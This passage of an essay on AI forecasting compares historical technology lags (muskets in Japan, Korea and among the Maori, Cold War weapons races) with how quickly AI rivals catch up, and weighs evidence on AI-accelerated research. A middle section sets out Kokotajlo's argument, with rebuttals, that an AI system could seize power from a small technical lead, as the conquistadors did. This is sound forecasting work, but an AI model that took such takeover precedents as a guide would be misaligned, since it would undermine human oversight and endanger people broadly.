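| Ming China | 30, 128, never, never | 128 years to never | up to 37 years |
| Ottomans | 30, 37, never, never | 37 years to never | up to 128 years |
| West Africa | 30, 37, 128, never | 37 to 128 years | never |
| Native American nations | 30, 37, 128, never | 37 to 128 years | never |

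Four of the five predictions fail. The Ottoman prediction succeeds only because its range is so wide, from 37 years to never. For Japan and Ming China, even the low end of the predicted range is more than three times the actual lag. The same four predictions fail if the Ming lag is counted from 1548 or the Ottoman lag from 1442.

Predicting from causes works better. Where traders sold muskets cheaply and in bulk, no society built a gun industry. Elsewhere, societies with skilled metalworkers and large armies usually built one. This rule fits all five societies, but that is weak evidence because the rule was drawn from those same cases, so it needs testing on others.

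### Korea and the Maori

Korea's court received matchlocks from the lord of Tsushima, a Japanese island, in about 1590 and did little with them. Japan invaded in 1592 with large numbers of musketeers. By 1593 the Korean admiral Yi Sun-sin had reported that his smiths had made working copies, and Japanese captives and deserters taught Koreans to make and fire guns. The army that Korea sent against the Manchus in 1619 included thousands of musketeers. Korea's copying lag was about three years and its production lag at most about 30, although some of the 1619 army's guns may have been captured or imported.

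The Maori of New Zealand first encountered guns in 1769, when James Cook's crew landed, or in 1642 if shots from Abel Tasman's Dutch ships count. Northern Maori carried a few muskets into battle in about 1807 and lost. In the 1820s the northern leader Hongi Hika raided his rivals with hundreds of muskets, and other tribes hurried to trade flax and food for their own. By the 1830s guns were common across the islands, though the Maori never made them in bulk.

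Korea and the Maori both fit the rule. Korea had no cheap supplier, and its metalworkers had been casting cannon for two centuries. The Maori could buy guns from visiting ships, but they also had no metalworking tradition, so a rule based on skill alone would have predicted the same result for them.

The new cases do not make the timing any easier to predict. The median production lag is 128 years for both the original five societies and all seven. The rule does predict whether a society will make guns at all, but for AI we already know that rivals build their own models.

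### Which cases people count

Japan comes up so often partly because it adopted guns quickly. A smith who learns a foreign secret within two years makes a better story than Futa Jallon's lack of a gun industry. Dropping the unfinished cases, which leaves the three original societies that reached mass production, lowers the median lag from 128 years to 37. AI also has a famous fast case, DeepSeek-R1, which beat o1-preview but not the full o1.

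A different selection effect comes from how researchers measure AI lags. They measure the time until the first rival in a group matches the leader, whereas the gun lags describe particular societies, fast or slow. If historians measured guns this way, the copying lag for the matchlock in East Asia might be Japan's one to two years, and China's would not count. Most countries have never produced a model near the frontier, so most AI lags would have no end date if researchers measured each country separately.

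A company that fears losing its lead should look at how soon its quickest rival could catch up. To judge whether most countries will be able to build advanced AI for themselves, we need to know how long the others will take, and the short lags in the news don't show that.

### Two broader base rates

The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the quickest-rival measure in *Superintelligence*, his 2014 book about AI far more capable than people. He compared six military and space technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union raced to develop.

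| Technology | First | Second | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | US, 1945 | USSR, 1949 | 49 |
| Fusion bomb | US, 1952 | USSR, 1953 | 36 |
| Satellite launch | USSR, 1957 | US, 1958 | 4 |
| Human spaceflight | USSR, 1961 | US, 1961 | 1 |
| Intercontinental missile | US, 1959 | USSR, 1960 | 4 |
| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | US, 1970 | USSR, 1975 | 60 |

Bostrom concluded that lags of a few months to a few years are typical of such projects. The median gap is 20 months, but the longest is 60 times the shortest. The fusion entry also depends on what counts as a match. Its 36-month gap does not fit the 1953 date, so it presumably runs to 1955, when the Soviet Union tested a two-stage bomb like the American one.

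These races resemble AI more closely than guns do, because both sides had skilled engineers, large budgets and a strong wish to catch up. But all six involve the same two countries, and other followers took far longer. France tested a fission bomb 15 years after the United States did, China 19 years after and North Korea 61.

In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn used a much larger sample, covering 15 technologies, from steamships to the internet, in 166 countries over two centuries. Few records give the date a technology first arrived, so they estimated it by fitting a model to each country's later use. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. For each decade later that a technology was invented, the average country adopted it about four years sooner after its invention.

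That trend supports the idea that leads now shrink faster than they did when armies used matchlocks. But Comin and Hobijn measured when people in a country began using a technology, not when anyone there could make it. Their 45-year figure is therefore closer to a use lag than to a copying lag, and it starts at invention instead of first contact. The use lag for AI models is already near zero, so it can't shrink much further even if the trend continues. Comin and Martí Mestieri later found that although arrival times had converged, the gap between rich and poor countries in how intensively they used new technologies had widened.

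### What a leader can do in the meantime

A lead can matter before it erodes. The Iroquois advantage in guns lasted about 25 years, long enough for them to destroy the Huron confederacy, though epidemics had already weakened the Huron. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 and conquered the Aztec capital a little over two years later, about a third of the time between Japan's first matchlocks and its first recorded gun battle. But leaders do not always use their advantage to take over the world, and the United States did not during the four years when it had the only atomic bombs. In Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter, one reader thought it could have done so by attacking Soviet cities at once. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany.

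Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes about AI forecasting, built a broader argument on such conquests in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020). Cortés landed with about 500 men, and Francisco Pizarro invaded the Inca empire with 168. Afonso de Albuquerque had seized strategic ports in the Indian Ocean for Portugal by 1513, usually with about a thousand European soldiers, and some of his enemies had more cannon than he did. Kokotajlo concluded that a small force with a modest edge in technology can defeat a much larger one if it also has better strategy and diplomacy. An AI system might therefore take power without an enormous technical lead.

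Matthew Barnett objected that disease was the main reason Europeans conquered the Americas. Smallpox killed between 60% and 90% of the Inca population within a few years, and Europeans failed to conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century, when they had a drug for malaria. Kokotajlo replied that disease did not help Afonso, and that even a 90% loss would have left the Aztecs and Incas with far more people than the invaders. He briefly limited his claim to times of chaos, then dropped that limit after reading three long histories.

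Barnett's objection is strong for Mexico and Peru, because an epidemic can wreck a government as well as reduce the population. Local allies also mattered. Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and at least 80,000 Native warriors at the final assault on the Aztec capital, so it is misleading to call this a victory of 1,000 men over an empire. Afonso's case is better evidence for the claim about technology and strategy, but he captured ports, not whole empires.

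Kokotajlo responded to the charge of selection bias by saying that he had looked for a third conqueror from the same period before he had heard of Afonso, and found one. His search was a fair test of whether more successes existed, but it doesn't show how often small expeditions failed, which we would need to know to estimate their odds of success.

### Does faster progress shorten a lead?

An earlier post, *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019), converted historical leads into AI leads. It started from the AI researcher Paul Christiano's forecast that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo thought a great power 30 years ahead of everyone else in the industrial era could have conquered the world. At that faster pace, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough. He put the chance that some AI project would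 gain such an advantage at 30% or more.

The conversion resembles dividing a lag by the doubling time, and both have the weakness of treating an advantage in one era as equivalent to one in another. One reader objected that if the Germany of 1939 were moved to 1910, it would soon run out of fuel, because the economy of 1910 could not supply its tanks.

Kokotajlo (2021) found a more serious mistake himself. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he explained that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose a leader has 30 ideas that its rival lacks, and the rival gains 10 ideas a year, so the leader is three years ahead. If the rival's progress speeds up tenfold, it gains 100 ideas a year, and a lead of 30 ideas lasts less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need 300 secret ideas.

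How the lead changes depends on where each side gets its ideas. If each side uses only its own ideas, they are like identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If 90% of the ideas are public, those ideas speed up both sides, and the lead in time shrinks. Kokotajlo concluded that this made a decisive lead much harder to maintain, and recommended leaving his original post out of a collection of the year's best.

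Kokotajlo may have conceded too much, because the power to dominate might depend on the lead in ideas rather than the lead in time. When a reader suggested this, he answered "Maybe". In the wind example, the lead in ideas still grows slightly, so a follower three months behind could be in more danger than one that was a year behind when progress was slower. Christiano agreed that a major country could pull far enough ahead to win a war, but doubted that a company could.

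### When AI speeds up AI research

The fourth premise is the only one we cannot test against the gun record. Suppose the leader needs 12 months of work at ordinary speed to build its next model, and a follower four months behind needs 16 months to match it. If AI doubles the leader's speed, the leader finishes in six months. The table shows how the lag changes with the help the follower gets.

| Help the follower gets from AI | Follower finishes after | New lag |
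|---|---|---|
| Double speed, at once | 8 months | 2 months |
| Double speed, 3 months later | 9.5 months | 3.5 months |
| Double speed, 4 months later | 10 months | 4 months |
| 1.5 times the speed, 4 months later | 12 months | 6 months |
| None | 16 months | 10 months |

If the follower gets the same help four months later, it repeats the leader's path four months behind. The lag stays the same even if the leader shares nothing and the follower has to build its own research tools. The lag shrinks if the follower can rent the leader's tools sooner, and grows if the follower gets less help or waits longer for it than the existing lag.

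A follower may get less help from AI systems that do research, because a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute can run fewer of them and test fewer of their ideas. The leader can also keep its best model for its own staff. Bostrom described how this could turn a short lead into a decisive one. In his example, a project takes nine months to reach the point where AI drives most of its own improvement, and only three more to reach a strongly superhuman level. If a rival on the same schedule starts six months later, the leader finishes three months before the rival reaches the nine-month point.

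It is hard to tell how much AI has sped up research. METR (2026) cited two self-reported estimates of how much AI raises productivity, about fourfold in Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview and about twofold in METR's own research. METR noted that both estimates came with warnings to interpret them with great caution. Anthropic's contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as before AI. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa calculated that this implies a more than twofold gain for each researcher under standard economic assumptions. But a researcher who writes code twice as fast may still have to wait for chips to run an experiment. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd thought the gains were noticeable but probably too small to speed up progress greatly.

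Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, before it is trained to reason and follow instructions, so a lower loss is better. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the losses of 13 models that OpenAI had trained since GPT-3.5, though he knew they would show competitors where the company stood. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to these figures, leaving out an internal OpenAI model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast.

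This does not mean that AI research became seven times as fast, or that AI caused the change. OpenAI's models had improved very little on this measure for years, so almost any later gain looks huge. According to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. The models still became far more capable because later training improved. For example, GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026).

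A backlog of research improvements could explain the bend in the line. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, pointed out that OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining, and that its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026 as the combined result of two years of research. OpenAI could then have applied those improvements with much more compute than before. This explanation fits the timing well and doesn't require AI to have contributed. But AI may also have contributed, and data on one company's 13 models cannot separate the two causes.

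Followers have also sped up. OpenAI's rate of improvement on the ECI roughly doubled in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025, according to a comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that a blogger began in 2024. Anthropic then overtook OpenAI. The blogger suspects that Anthropic got the same gain from reasoning methods about a year after OpenAI, rather than a new gain from AI-assisted research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found an earlier acceleration on three of four measures and also attributes it to reasoning models.

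Anthropic has ample funding and compute, so its recovery is weaker evidence about followers with few chips. Open-weight developers are a better test of such followers. Their lag on general indexes has shown no clear trend since early 2025, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's short 64-day lag came nine months after OpenAI's loss began to fall faster.

Leaders might also choose to slow down. Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits based on loss and other measures, and that none should cross a limit until it can understand and monitor its models well enough. In response, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, but warned that loss leaves out everything a model learns in later training. If the leading companies kept to such limits and their rivals did not, the rivals would catch up sooner, regardless of how much AI was helping each side.
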